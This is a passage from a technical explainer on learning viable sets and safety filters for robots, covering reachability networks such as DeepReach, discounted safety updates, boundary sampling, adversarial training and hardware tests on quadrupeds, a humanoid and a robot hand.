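The program reduces computation mainly by searching for actions more efficiently. Since $f$ is smooth, the program can follow its gradient towards a good action instead of trying every action on a grid. For a system with four state variables and two action variables, the full grid has a trillion state-action pairs. If the gradient search needs 50 simulated steps per state, one round over the 100 million grid states takes 5 billion steps, which is 200 times fewer. The computing time no longer grows exponentially with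 the number of action variables. However, the search can miss a viable action if unviable ones lie between it and the starting guess, and the program would then delete a safe state.

The states still come from a grid, so the computation still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Inner and outer capture basin approximation with support vector machines* (2011), which applies the idea to reaching a target, also depends on a grid. It approximates the true set from inside and from outside, and the gap between the two approximations indicates the error. Both converge to the true set only as the grid spacing goes to zero.

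### Does learning the safety measure scale better?

Heim claims in his thesis that running the 2019 measure-learning algorithm inside a simulator "scales better than the brute-force computation" of his earlier work. The algorithm chooses its own samples and generalises between them, so it does not need a grid of simulated transitions.

The learner used 500 samples for the runner, while the brute-force study used 640,000 state-action pairs. That grid was finer than necessary, but even 100 values per variable would have meant 10,000 pairs, 20 times as many as the learner used. Heim and Spröwitz had also proposed concentrating samples near the edge of the viable set, where they are most informative, and a learner can do that.

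Heim and colleagues tested only systems with one state variable and one action variable and reported no computing times, so their results don't show how the method scales as variables are added. For a larger system, they would also lack the true sets that helped them set up the Gaussian process.

In its standard form, the Gaussian process stores a correlation for every pair of samples, so memory grows with the square of the number of samples and fitting time grows with the cube. For 500 samples, the table of correlations takes about 2 megabytes. Using 500 samples for two variables corresponds to about 22 per variable, which, roughly extrapolating, would mean 250,000 samples for four variables and 125 million for six. The simulator could easily supply these, since 125 million is 8,000 times fewer than the six-variable grid requires. But the table would take 500 gigabytes for four variables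 and 125 million gigabytes for six. By this estimate, the Gaussian process would exhaust an ordinary computer's memory at four variables, while the grid computation would still finish in an afternoon.

The true growth could be slower, because many of the 500 samples may have been redundant and a learner that discarded those would need less memory. The update also adds computation, because it requires the size of the set of viable actions at the next state. Checking 100 values per action variable takes 100 predictions for a runner with one landing angle and a trillion for a robot with six motors, although a random sample of actions could give an estimate.

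Heim adds in the thesis that higher-dimensional systems will require further tools, and expects progress from using a model of the robot's dynamics, which the 2019 algorithm omits by design. Researchers who later studied larger systems mostly replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks, which do not need to store a correlation for every pair of samples.

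## How does learning in simulation extend viable sets to larger systems?

Unlike a grid, a neural network describes a set with a fixed number of parameters, and each extra state variable adds only one input. Training the network is difficult because networks normally learn from examples with known answers, and for a large robot nobody knows which states are viable. Researchers have therefore trained networks to satisfy the reachability equation at random states, updated them from simulated trials, or fitted them to boundary points computed by optimal control.

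### Fitting the reachability equation

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, train a network that takes a state and a time and outputs a value $V(s,t)$. This is the worst-case reachability value, counted only from time $t$ to a final time $T$. At time $T$ only the present margin counts, so $V(s,T) = \text{margin}(s)$. Before that, $V$ has to satisfy the continuous-time form of the reachability equation:

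$$\min\Big(\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_a \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(s,a,d),\ \ \text{margin}(s) - V\Big) = 0$$

Here $f$ is the rate at which the state changes and $\nabla V$ is the slope of $V$ with respect to the state, so the first term is the rate at which $V$ changes as the robot moves. The equation holds when $V$ stays constant along the safest motion, or when the robot's current margin is its smallest.

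The network can learn from this equation without being given the true values. Suppose a car is $x$ metres from a wall, approaches it at speed $v$ and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop, so its true value, given enough time, is $x - v^2/2$. Under full braking this value stays constant, and the left side of the equation is zero. A half-trained network might output $x - v^2/4$ instead. At 2 metres per second, this makes the left side −1, and training adjusts the parameters to bring it towards zero.

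A constant lower than every margin also satisfies the equation everywhere, so Bansal and Tomlin add a second term to the training loss, which penalises the network if its output at time $T$ differs from the margin. Training begins at $T$ and works slowly back to earlier times, with 65,000 states drawn uniformly at random in each round. Because the loss depends on slopes, they use a network built from sine functions. Three more common designs had errors about ten times as large.

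| System | State variables | Training time | Mean squared error against the exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuer and evader, relative position | 3 | 16 hours | 0.00019 |
| The same game, positions of both vehicles | 6 | 17 hours | 0.00021 |
| One pursuer and two evaders | 9 | 20 hours | no exact solution |
| Two cars passing a stranded vehicle | 10 | 25 hours | no exact solution |

In the three-variable game, the learned set differed from a grid solver's by 0.43% of the volume. This figure seems to include both states wrongly labeled safe and states wrongly labeled unsafe. The six-variable game is the same problem written with more coordinates than it needs, so Bansal and Tomlin could still check the learned set against the exact solution.

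In a nine-variable system with one pursuer and two evaders, the network found positions from which the pursuer can force the evaders to collide with each other. Engineers usually approximate the set of unsafe positions by combining the sets for each pair of vehicles, which misses these positions. In simulation, the evaders collided when a chase started from one of these positions and narrowly escaped when it started just outside the region.

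The two-vehicle sets use a horizon of only one second. A set with a short horizon can include states from which failure is unavoidable a little later, just as the list can after a few rounds of the striking-out procedure. A longer horizon gives a better approximation of the viability kernel but makes the set harder to learn.

### More accurate versions of DeepReach

Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, report that DeepReach becomes less accurate as systems become more complex. One cause is that the penalty at time $T$ only encourages the right answer there. They build the condition into the output instead, for example as

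$$V(s,t) = \text{margin}(s) + (T - t) \times \text{network output}$$

At $t = T$ the second term vanishes, so the value is correct whatever the network outputs. The loss therefore needs only one term, and the engineer no longer has to balance two.

*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) adds training examples with approximate answers. Predictive control simulates the robot over the horizon and searches for the action sequence that keeps it safest. If there is no adversary, the robot can achieve the smallest margin along that run, so the true value is at least that high. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026), these runs give the network a starting point, and the method keeps refining them during training. A later version covers games against an adversary.

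Paudel and Borquez use DeepReach for robots that can only estimate their own state. They add the uncertainty of the estimate to the state, which takes $n(n+1)/2$ extra variables for a robot that estimates $n$ quantities, so a car with three state variables becomes a problem with nine. In simulation, the resulting filters nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred when a filter treated the estimate as exact.

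### The discounted safety update

DeepReach needs a formula for the robot's motion, but reinforcement learning needs only a simulator that returns the next state. Reinforcement learning therefore suits legged robots, whose contacts with the ground are hard to express in one smooth formula. The simulated robot tries actions, and the learner trains a safety critic on the recorded transitions.

The undiscounted reachability equation makes a poor training target because it has more than one solution. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the technical reason: the update is not a contraction, meaning that it need not bring two different guesses closer together. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, therefore introduced a discounted update:

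$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\text{margin}(s) + \gamma \min\Big(\text{margin}(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big)$$

*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. Each update then multiplies the largest difference between two guesses by at most $\gamma$, because taking a minimum or maximum cannot enlarge a difference. Repeated updates therefore reach the same solution from any starting guess.

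However, that solution is too optimistic. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable crash, where it is −1. The crashed state has a value of −1. One step earlier the value is $(1-\gamma) - \gamma = 1 - 2\gamma$, and each further step back follows $V_n = (1-\gamma) + \gamma V_{n-1}$. A state $n$ steps from the crash therefore gets

$$V_n = 1 - 2\gamma^n$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is −0.01 at 68 steps from the crash and 0.0003 at 69 steps, so the learned set counts a doomed state as safe if the crash is 69 or more steps away. The table shows how this limit changes with $\gamma$ for a robot that makes 50 decisions per second. The last column gives the number of full updates guaranteed to shrink an initial error to 1% of its size.

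| $\gamma$ | First false-safe state | Time before the crash | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 0.14 s | 44 |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 1.4 s | 459 |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 13.9 s | 4,603 |

Discounting by itself can only raise the value, because it gives extra weight to the present margin, which is never lower than the smallest margin along the trajectory ahead. The set defined by an exact solution of the discounted equation therefore contains the whole viability kernel and possibly some states from which failure is unavoidable.

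### Remedies for the optimism

The simplest remedy is to raise $\gamma$, because the solution approaches the undiscounted value as $\gamma$ approaches 1. An engineer can start with a low $\gamma$, so that learning converges quickly, and raise it during training. Looking ten times as far ahead takes about ten times as many updates.

A designer can also make the margin at a crash more negative. If it is −9 instead of −1, a state $n$ steps from the crash has a value of $1 - 10\gamma^n$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first false-safe state is 230 steps from the crash. The required size of the margin grows exponentially with the delay, as does the penalty in *Safe Value Functions*.

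Other researchers change the equation so that the value has the correct sign for any $\gamma$. A simple rule of this kind is

$$V(s) = \min\Big(\text{margin}(s),\ \gamma \max_a V(s')\Big)$$

In the example it gives $-\gamma^n$, which is negative no matter how far away the crash is. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) develops an update that is a contraction and keeps the correct boundary. In numerical tests, its results closely matched those of conventional reachability solvers.

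A correct sign is less useful if the value is tiny. Under the simple rule, a state from which the robot can stay safe forever has a value of 0, while a state 500 steps from a crash has a value of −0.007 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A small fitting error in the network could cause either state to be misclassified. Wang and Zhang (2026) raise this objection to exponential discounting in general in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

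*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a set the engineer already knows is safe. If the robot's motion is deterministic, a state's value is $\beta^k$ when the robot first reaches that set after $k$ steps without failing, and zero when it never does. The discount factor $\beta$ lowers the value of later arrivals but keeps it above zero, so discounting doesn't change which states have positive value. These states form a back-reachable set, which can be smaller than the kernel.

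Giving the robot a target can also reverse the error of ordinary discounting, making the learned set too small instead of unsafe. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, train a value function for reaching a target while avoiding failure. If the robot scores −1 away from the target and 1 at it, and there are no obstacles, a state $n$ steps away has a value of $2\gamma^n - 1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the learned set leaves out states 69 or more steps from the target, even though the robot could reach the target from them. Hsu and colleagues checked their method against analytic and numerical solutions, and by extensive simulation in two high-dimensional systems.

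### A safety critic for a humanoid

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applied the discounted update to a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot failed if any part of it entered a protected region, such as the space around a person, but falling over did not count as a failure.

A computer cannot list every combination of 29 joint commands to find the safest one. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a second network, the backup actor, to propose the action that the critic scores as safest. They use that action in the critic's training target. A third network serves as the safety filter. Its training loss penalises large corrections and, much more heavily, actions that the critic scores as unsafe. If the critic scores no action as safe, the same loss steers the filter towards the one with the least predicted harm. In smaller tests, a filter that searched through 1,025 random actions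 took 18 times as long.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on a problem where they knew the exact viable set. A point with limited acceleration had to stay within one unit of the origin, while the reward encouraged it to move outwards. Every simulated run from a viable start stayed safe, and the total reward was within 1% of the optimal controller's. The learned boundary was close to the exact one at the states the runs visited, but this doesn't show that it was accurate everywhere. When they left the backup actor's runs out of the training data, the share of safe runs fell to 84% on average. They suggest that the critic then had to score actions unlike any in its training data.

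The humanoid had two tasks, walking near protected regions and recovering from a push near them. Each number in the table is the share of 4,096 simulated runs that stayed safe. The simple filter treats the robot as if it could change its velocity instantly, and the table gives the filter's best result over four settings.

| Task | No filter | Simple filter | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 80.37% | 99.95% | 99.95% |
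| After a push | 21.53% | 84.52% | 85.45% |

In the walking task, at the same level of safety, the robot kept 97% of its unfiltered reward with FAITH and 90% with the simple filter. In the push task, FAITH was about one percentage point safer than the simple filter, and the robot gave up reward by falling away from the person.

In the 15% of pushed runs that failed, some pushes may have made contact unavoidable, and in other runs the critic or the filter may have made a mistake. Nobody has computed this robot's viable set, so Zhang and colleagues could not tell these cases apart, and they report no rate of false-safe states. They also acknowledge that the controller has no formal guarantee because of discounting and learning errors.

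### Learning from recorded data

Wang and Zhang's method learns from a fixed set of recordings, so it needs no new trials. It follows the striking-out procedure but replaces the list with a series of networks. The network at layer $k$ predicts whether the robot can stay safe for $k$ more steps. Its target for a recorded transition is 1 if the robot did not fail and the next state belongs to the set from layer $k-1$, and 0 otherwise. The targets don't shrink as the horizon grows, so the method needs no discount.

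A state is viable if even one action from it is safe, but the recordings contain only some of the robot's possible actions. The networks therefore estimate what share of the recorded actions in a state lead to the previous layer's set, and the algorithm keeps the state if that share is at least 10%. This rule can delete a viable state whose only safe action is rare in the data. The deletion is permanent and can spread to the states that lead there, like a false zero in the table of the safety measure. To limit such deletions, the algorithm keeps any recorded state from which the recording continued safely for $k$ steps.

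Wang and Zhang tested the method on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must steer around a circular obstacle. The car has three state variables, so they could compute a reference set on a grid. They compared the method with FVI, which keeps the correct boundary and uses the car's equations, and with FISOR, which applies a discounted update to the same 200,000 recorded transitions. Overlap is the volume shared by the learned and reference sets, divided by the volume of their union.

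| Method | Overlap | Doomed states called safe | Viable states called unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FVI | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

Wang and Zhang's method is fast and accurate here, but its rate of false-safe states is twice FVI's. FISOR made no false-safe errors even though it discounts. A car that can no longer avoid this obstacle hits it within about one second, or ten steps, so a discount close to 1 doesn't hide the crash. FISOR is probably cautious because it estimates the best action's value from the recorded actions, and that estimate can be too low.

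The method was also tested on 17 benchmark tasks with simulated robots and cars, where its average safety cost was 3 to 4% of the permitted limit, the lowest of the seven methods compared. These tasks had no reference set, so the results show how the controllers behaved but not how accurate the learned boundary was.

### Computing points on the boundary

Most random states are clearly inside or clearly outside the viable set, so they give little information about where its boundary lies. *VBOC* (La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete, 2023) computes points exactly on the boundary. For a robot arm, it fixes the joint positions and the direction of motion, then solves for the highest speed from which the arm can still come to rest without exceeding a limit. For example, a joint that is 0.5 radians from its limit and can brake at 4 radians per second squared has a highest viable speed of 2 radians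 per second.

If the motors can hold the arm still in every position, any speed lower than a viable one in the same direction is also viable, because the arm can follow the same path more slowly. The highest viable speed for each position and direction therefore describes the entire kernel. The network learns to predict this speed, so it needs no examples of unviable states. The rest of the stopping motion often follows the kernel's boundary too, at least until it touches a limit, so each solution can supply several training points.

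La Rocca and colleagues tested the method on simulated pendulums with one, two and three links. They compared it with active learning, which picks the most informative states to classify, and with a method that repeatedly applies the reachability equation using a network. The table gives the typical error in the highest viable speed, in radians per second. Each joint had a speed limit of 10 radians per second.

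| Links | State variables | VBOC | Active learning | Repeated reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 4.0 |

VBOC took 13 seconds for one link. For three links, it took less than 30 minutes to match the accuracy that active learning reached after six hours. Repeated reachability did worst because the errors of each network carry over into the next round.

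The reference points came from the same optimal control solver, not from an independent grid. La Rocca and colleagues also do not report how often the network predicted too high a speed, the error that creates false-safe states. An engineer could reduce every predicted speed by a fixed fraction, but the smaller set might not be control-invariant.

The method assumes that an arm in a viable state can always come to rest. It also needs smooth dynamics, which excludes contact with rigid surfaces. The tests included joint limits but no obstacles.

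Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, sample the boundary of the viable set for a racing car that must stay on an oval track. They look for trajectories that touch the edge of the track without crossing it, so the car is moving parallel to the edge at the moment of contact. They then use Pontryagin's principle, a set of conditions that any optimal control must satisfy, to calculate backwards from the point of contact to earlier states on the trajectory.

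DeepReach trains on these states with its loss unchanged. About 60% of the samples come from the boundary trajectories, shifted sideways by up to 10 centimetres so that they include both safe and unsafe states. The rest come from the interior of the track.

The model has eight state variables and a ninth input that sets how cautious the filter is. Dallas and colleagues compared their sampling with uniform sampling near the track edge. They report training time in epochs, or passes through the training data, instead of hours.

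| Network and training | Overlap with reference, uniform | Overlap with reference, Pontryagin | Failure rate, uniform | Failure rate, Pontryagin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 30,000 epochs | 40% | 70% | 66% | 30% |
| 3 layers, 30,000 epochs | 51% | 60% | 50% | 45% |

The advantage shrank with more training. After 70,000 epochs, the three-layer networks had overlaps of 72% and 75%, and failure rates eventually fell to about 8%. Looking further ahead made the problem harder for both methods. With a six-second horizon, 47% of the tests failed under uniform sampling and 36% under the new method. The set produced by uniform sampling was also visibly too optimistic. Dallas and colleagues do not report a separate rate for unsafe states classified as safe.

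### What the computing cost now depends on

The two versions of the pursuit game show why adding state variables is less of a problem for a network than for a grid. A grid with 101 points per variable grows from about a million points to a trillion when the game goes from three variables to six. DeepReach's network has 512 units in its first layer, so three more inputs add 1,536 parameters. Training took one hour longer, and the error hardly changed. The boundary is no more complicated with six variables, because in both versions it depends only on where the vehicles are relative to each other.

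A network needs more parameters and more training when the boundary has more bends, sharp edges or separate pockets. Extra variables often, but not always, add such detail. Bansal and Tomlin suggest that the value functions of many common robots have a simple underlying structure. They don't expect their method to avoid exponential growth in general, since a boundary could have different detail in every region of the state space.

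La Rocca and colleagues report that the computation VBOC requires still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Learning only the boundary removes one dimension, so with 100 values per variable, a system with six variables needs 10 billion points instead of a trillion. For a system with three links, the network's error on new states was twice its error on the training data, which suggests that the samples no longer covered the boundary densely enough.

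For small systems, a grid is still the better choice. DeepReach evaluated about 7 billion random states for the three-variable game, while the grid solver used a million points. Tabbara and colleagues' grid program also classifies most states in a pursuit problem of the same size, with a guarantee that those classifications are correct.

### Checking a set that no grid can reproduce

The networks are most useful for systems too large for a grid, but researchers have no independent solution to compare them with in those cases. Bansal and Tomlin's check on the six-variable game confirms that the training works with six inputs, but not that it would work for a boundary that depends on all six.

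Dallas and colleagues used a larger DeepReach network, trained on more data for 300,000 epochs, as their reference. An overlap of 75% measures the smaller network's agreement with this reference. If both networks miss the same states from which failure is unavoidable, the comparison cannot reveal the error.

Simulation allows a more direct test, in which the engineer starts the robot in states that the learned set counts as safe and lets the learned controller try to keep it safe. If the robot stays safe throughout the run, its starting state was safe for at least that long. If it fails, failure may have been unavoidable from that state, or the controller may have chosen badly. The share of tested states that end in failure is therefore an upper limit on the share from which failure was unavoidable within the length of the run.

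Random starts can miss a small pocket of errors. If failure is unavoidable from 0.01% of the states in a supposedly safe set, 4,096 random starts will miss all of those states about 66% of the time. A robot whose task pushes it towards the boundary may enter such a pocket far more often than random sampling would. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes how to turn samples into a probabilistic safety guarantee for a learned set.

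## What happens when a set learned in simulation is used on a real robot?

A viable set learned in a simulator can be wrong for the physical robot because the robot's friction, delays and motor strength never match the simulated values exactly. If a recovery works in the simulator but not on the robot, the set contains false-safe states, even if it is correct for the simulator.

Suppose the real five-state spaceship has a weak thruster, so that thrust 2 in state 3 takes it down to state 4 instead of holding it in place. This changes only one of the twelve entries in the transition table, but every thrust from state 3 now ends in a crash. State 3 is therefore no longer viable, and the kernel shrinks from {1, 2, 3} to {1, 2}. The pair (2, 0) also drops out of the viable set because it leads to state 3, even though the simulator predicted its next state correctly. A filter built from the simulator's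 set would still allow that pair.

With continuous states, the same error moves the boundary of the set. The quadrotor in the earlier example, descending at 2 metres per second, needed 0.40 metres to stop according to its model. If its real thrust slows it at only 4 metres per second squared instead of 5, and commands arrive 0.05 seconds late, it needs 0.60 metres. Every height between 0.40 and 0.60 metres is then false-safe at that speed. A filter that intervenes only at the computed boundary would start braking at 0.40 metres, and the quadrotor would hit the floor at about 1.3 metres per second. Such a filter allows the robot to reach the boundary, where the simulator's errors matter most.

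### Training against an adversary

Engineers commonly vary the simulated friction, masses and delays at random during training, so that a controller must work on a range of robots. A safety critic trained this way learns an average over that range. Suppose thrust 2 fails to hold the spaceship in state 3 on 5% of simulated steps. With the safety margins used earlier and the discounted update at $\gamma = 0.9$, the critic's value for state 3 is 0.91. This counts as safe, although the ship lasts only 20 steps there on average. If an adversary decides when the thrust fails, the value is −0.21, and the filter keeps the ship out of state 3.

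For *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks in simulation. One is a safety controller that learns to keep a quadruped from failing, and the other is an adversary that learns to make it fail, using disturbances that also represent the simulator's errors. On the robot, the filter simulates each proposed action, followed by the safety controller taking over while the adversary disturbs the robot. It allows the action only if the robot does not fail in this simulation. The filter uses the quadruped's full 36-dimensional dynamics instead of a simplified model. The researchers tested it on two different quadrupeds without retraining, both while the robots were being tugged and on terrain that the simulator did not include.

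An adversary tests a controller only against the disturbances the designer allows, and only as well as it has learned to use them. *MAGICS* (2024) presents a training method proven to converge to a local solution, where small changes help neither the robot nor the adversary. A stronger adversary may therefore still exist. In simulation and on hardware, quadruped controllers trained with the method withstood tugging forces more consistently than those from an earlier robust method without an adversary.

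In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used MAGICS to train a safety filter for the Unitree Go2, a quadruped with 12 leg motors. The robot plays a touchdown game in which one player tries to reach a line and the other tries to stop it. A player that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately. The filter searches for an action that the safety critic accepts and that is as close as possible to the proposed one. If it finds none, it uses a fallback policy. The researchers trained the playing policy with the filter in place, then tested it against a human for ten rounds in each role.

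They compared it with four unfiltered policies that had learned safety and the game together. One was trained in episodes that ended at the first violation, one was penalized for violations, and two were trained with a limit on the expected number of violations. The table gives rounds out of ten.

| Training method | Attacking: safe | Attacking: touchdown | Defending: safe | Defending: held the line |
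|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 8 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Episode ends at a violation | 6 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Penalty | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Limit, constrained updates | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Limit, adaptive penalty | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

The only perfect safety record belongs to a defender that never stopped the human, because it wandered across the field without contesting the attack.

The filtered robot broke a rule in 3 of its 20 rounds. With so few rounds, its true failure rate could be as high as 34%, at 95% confidence, and its lead over the second row could be due to chance. The human also ran faster against the filtered robot, which made its rounds harder but less comparable. No hardware test ran the same policy without the filter, so the trials do not isolate the filter's contribution. They do suggest that the filter transferred without a large loss, since the policy was safe in 88% of simulated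 games of the same kind and 85% of the real rounds.

Zhang and colleagues moved FAITH, their filter for the Unitree G1 humanoid, from simulation to the physical robot and used boxes in place of a person. After a light push, the robot regained its balance without touching the boxes, and after a strong push, it fell away from them onto its legs and torso. The controller acted 50 times per second, but the laser scanner measured the surroundings only ten times per second, so the controller used each scan for several decisions. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 10 centimetres between scans.

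These runs are demonstrations, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how many hardware runs were safe or unsafe. They also did not measure the effects of scanner noise or delays. The 99.95% safety rate for walking comes from simulation alone. Confirming it on the robot at 95% confidence would take about 6,000 walks in a row without a violation.

### A hand that must not drop things

An engineer can also make the simulator more accurate before training. Chuang, Shah and colleagues did this in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) for the LEAP hand, a robot hand with 16 motorised joints. They put one of its motors on a pendulum test bench, recorded how it moved and fitted a model of its friction and voltage response, which they used for all 16 joints. To measure the delays, they played the same motion on the real hand and in the simulator and found the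 time shift that aligned the two. They also varied friction, masses and delays at random during training, and pushed the simulated object.

The hand has to move an object to one requested position and orientation after another, with the wrist at any angle. A failure is a drop, defined as the object moving more than 0.3 metres from the hand. The filter is a network that adds a correction $\delta$ to the 16 numbers of each proposed action. In training it earns, for every step on which the hand still holds the object,

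$$r = \frac{1}{1 + w\,\|\delta\|^2/16}$$

A step is worth 1 with no correction, and 0.995 with $w = 0.5$ and a typical correction of 10% of the action limit on each joint. The filter therefore learns to hold on to the object for as long as possible with small corrections. It uses neither a safety margin nor the reachability equation. The weight $w$ is an input to the network, so an operator can make the filter more or less cautious without retraining. The method is a version of ResSafe, which other researchers developed for humanoids.

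Chuang and colleagues tested the real hand on four objects at six wrist orientations, with 50 goals per run. Each row of the table covers 1,200 goals with a time limit of 10 seconds each, for a total of 13.3 hours. Either motion-capture cameras around the room or a single depth camera on the wrist tracked the object.

| Tracking | Filter | Goals reached | Drops | Mean time to first drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
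| Motion capture | no | 1,142 | 16 | 334 s |
| Motion capture | yes | 1,098 | 4 | 465 s |
| Wrist camera | no | 862 | 88 | 228 s |
| Wrist camera | yes | 800 | 46 | 354 s |

A run lasts at most 500 seconds, and runs without a drop count as 500.

There were enough of these trials to estimate a failure rate. With motion capture and the filter, the hand dropped the object on 0.33% of goals, and the true rate for such goals is probably below 0.8%. If the filter made no difference, 20 drops would split as unevenly as 16 to 4 only about 1% of the time. The 0.8% and 1% figures assume that drops are independent, which is only roughly true when goals are attempted one after another in the same run.

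With motion capture, drops on the real hand were, if anything, rarer than in simulation, although the two test procedures differed slightly. With the wrist camera, however, the real hand reached only 54% of goals with a knife and 50% with a wineglass, compared with 90% and 84% in simulation. Position estimates for these two objects sometimes had large errors that never occurred in the simulator. The filter, which relied on the same camera, cut drops of the other three objects from 37 to 6. Drops of the wineglass fell only from 51 to 40, a difference that could easily be chance.

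### Did reachability-based filters do better?

Chuang and colleagues also trained a safety critic with the discounted reachability update and built two filters from it. One switches to a fallback policy when the critic predicts a failure. The other, the smooth filter, searches between the proposed action and the fallback for the action closest to the proposed one that keeps the critic's value from falling too quickly. They compared these two filters with their main filter only in simulation, using one object, a rubber duck, and 51,200 goals per filter. The table shows two of the settings they tried for the smooth filter.

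| Filter | Goals reached | Drops per 100 goals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1 |
| Learned correction, $w = 0.5$ | 91.3% | 4.5 |
| Reachability, smooth, less cautious | 87.4% | 6.6 |
| Reachability, smooth, more cautious | 82.0% | 4.8 |
| Reachability, switching | 79.3% | 8.2 |

The simpler filter did better on both measures. Chuang and colleagues suggest that this is because drops are hard to predict. An object in an apparently firm grip can slip after a barely visible change in how the fingers move, so a filter that waits until it predicts a failure often acts too late. Small corrections at every step may keep the grip firm. The safety margin may also have contributed, because it measures how far the object is from the hand, which is a poor indicator of how firmly the fingers hold it.

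One object and one implementation are too little evidence for a general conclusion. The two kinds of filter also used different training algorithms, which may explain part of the gap. By contrast, in Zhang and colleagues' simulated humanoid walking tests, the reachability-based filter was as safe as a simple hand-designed one that ignored the robot's inertia, and it kept more of the reward. No test on physical hardware has yet compared a reachability-based filter with a simpler learned one on the same task.

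### Supervised practice before deployment

A robot can also practise under supervision before anyone relies on it. In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022), a simulated robot first learns a policy for the task, a backup policy for staying safe, and a safety critic based on reachability. It then continues learning in more realistic surroundings, where failures would matter more, and the backup takes over whenever the critic classifies the proposed action as unsafe. Before deploying the robot, the researchers compute a statistical bound on how well the policies will do in new surroundings of the same kind.

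The middle stage is well suited to correcting false-safe errors left over from simulation, where the critic accepts an unsafe state. The robot enters states that the critic accepts, so these errors lead to failures that the critic can learn from. It is harder to correct the critic when it wrongly rejects a state, because the backup steers the robot away from that state and the robot collects little evidence that it is safe.

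Hsu, Ren and colleagues tested the approach on camera-based navigation in simulated rooms of varying realism, then on a quadruped robot in real indoor spaces. Supervised practice mostly prevents collisions at walking pace, which a person or a padded wall can make harmless. A supervisor can give less help to a drone that has to learn which states it can't recover from.

### Correcting the set during operation

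Conditions can also change after deployment, when a battery weakens or the wind picks up. In *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) recompute the reachability value function while the robot runs. They start from any approximate function, such as a learned one, and repeatedly apply the reachability update on a grid. Each update accounts for any new obstacle, weaker motor or stronger disturbance the robot has sensed. Starting from an approximately correct function avoids most of the computation, because only the states affected by the change need new values.

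RefineCBF updates the whole grid and can both shrink and enlarge the safe set. A more cautious variant only lets the set shrink until it is control-invariant, then lets it grow. HJ-Patch updates only the cells near the boundary whose values might be wrong, so it needs less computation but can never enlarge the set.

Tonkens and colleagues prove that no update adds a false-safe state in the cautious variant or HJ-Patch. For the spaceship with the weak thruster, the starting set is {1, 2, 3}. One update removes state 3, since its best thrust now leads to state 4, and the remaining set {1, 2} is correct. The ship will still crash if it was hovering in state 3 when the thruster weakened, however quickly the function improves. Tonkens and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee safety during such a change.

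They tested RefineCBF on hardware in three situations.

| Robot and change | Trials | With updates | Without knowledge of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, a block falls across its path | 5 | reached the goal | collided |
| Quadrotor, an obstacle hidden behind another | 10 | 10 successes | 10 collisions |
| Quadrotor, a fan blowing in a narrow passage | 10 | 9 successes | 10 collisions |

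Ten successes in ten trials are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, and nine in ten with a rate of up to 39%. The difference from the other column is far too large to be chance, but the controller in that column used the same algorithm and had no information about the change. The experiment therefore shows that a filter needs current information and can use it in time. It does not compare the method with other ways of adapting.

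The robots also had unusually good information. A motion-capture system tracked them, and the researchers simulated the sensors that detected the obstacles and the wind. They had measured the fan in advance and supplied a disturbance bound for each fan speed. The quadrotors of Fisac and colleagues had to infer disturbances from their own accelerations, which is slower and less certain. The recalculation ran two to five times per second on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, and it took up to two seconds to settle after the hidden obstacle appeared. The models had at most four state variables, the usual limit for a grid.

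For the safety measure, Heim's thesis similarly proposes learning a set in simulation and then refining it with data from the operating robot. The 2019 learning rule could do this without a model. Suppose it starts with the simulator's table for the spaceship. When the real ship tries thrust 2 in state 3, it sinks to state 4, where the table already lists no viable thrust, so the learner immediately records 0. The ship then crashes. The entry for (2, 0) is still positive, and correcting it takes another trial and a second crash. Without the simulator's table, the learner would need at least four crashes.

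Tonkens and colleagues' method would correct both entries without a crash, as long as a sensor reports the weak thruster while the ship is in state 1 or 2 and the model describes what a weak thruster does. Recalculation handles changes that the designer foresaw and the robot can measure. Learning from outcomes also handles changes nobody modeled, but only after the robot encounters them. Heim's proposal has not had a hardware test of this kind.

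### Learning the set from camera images

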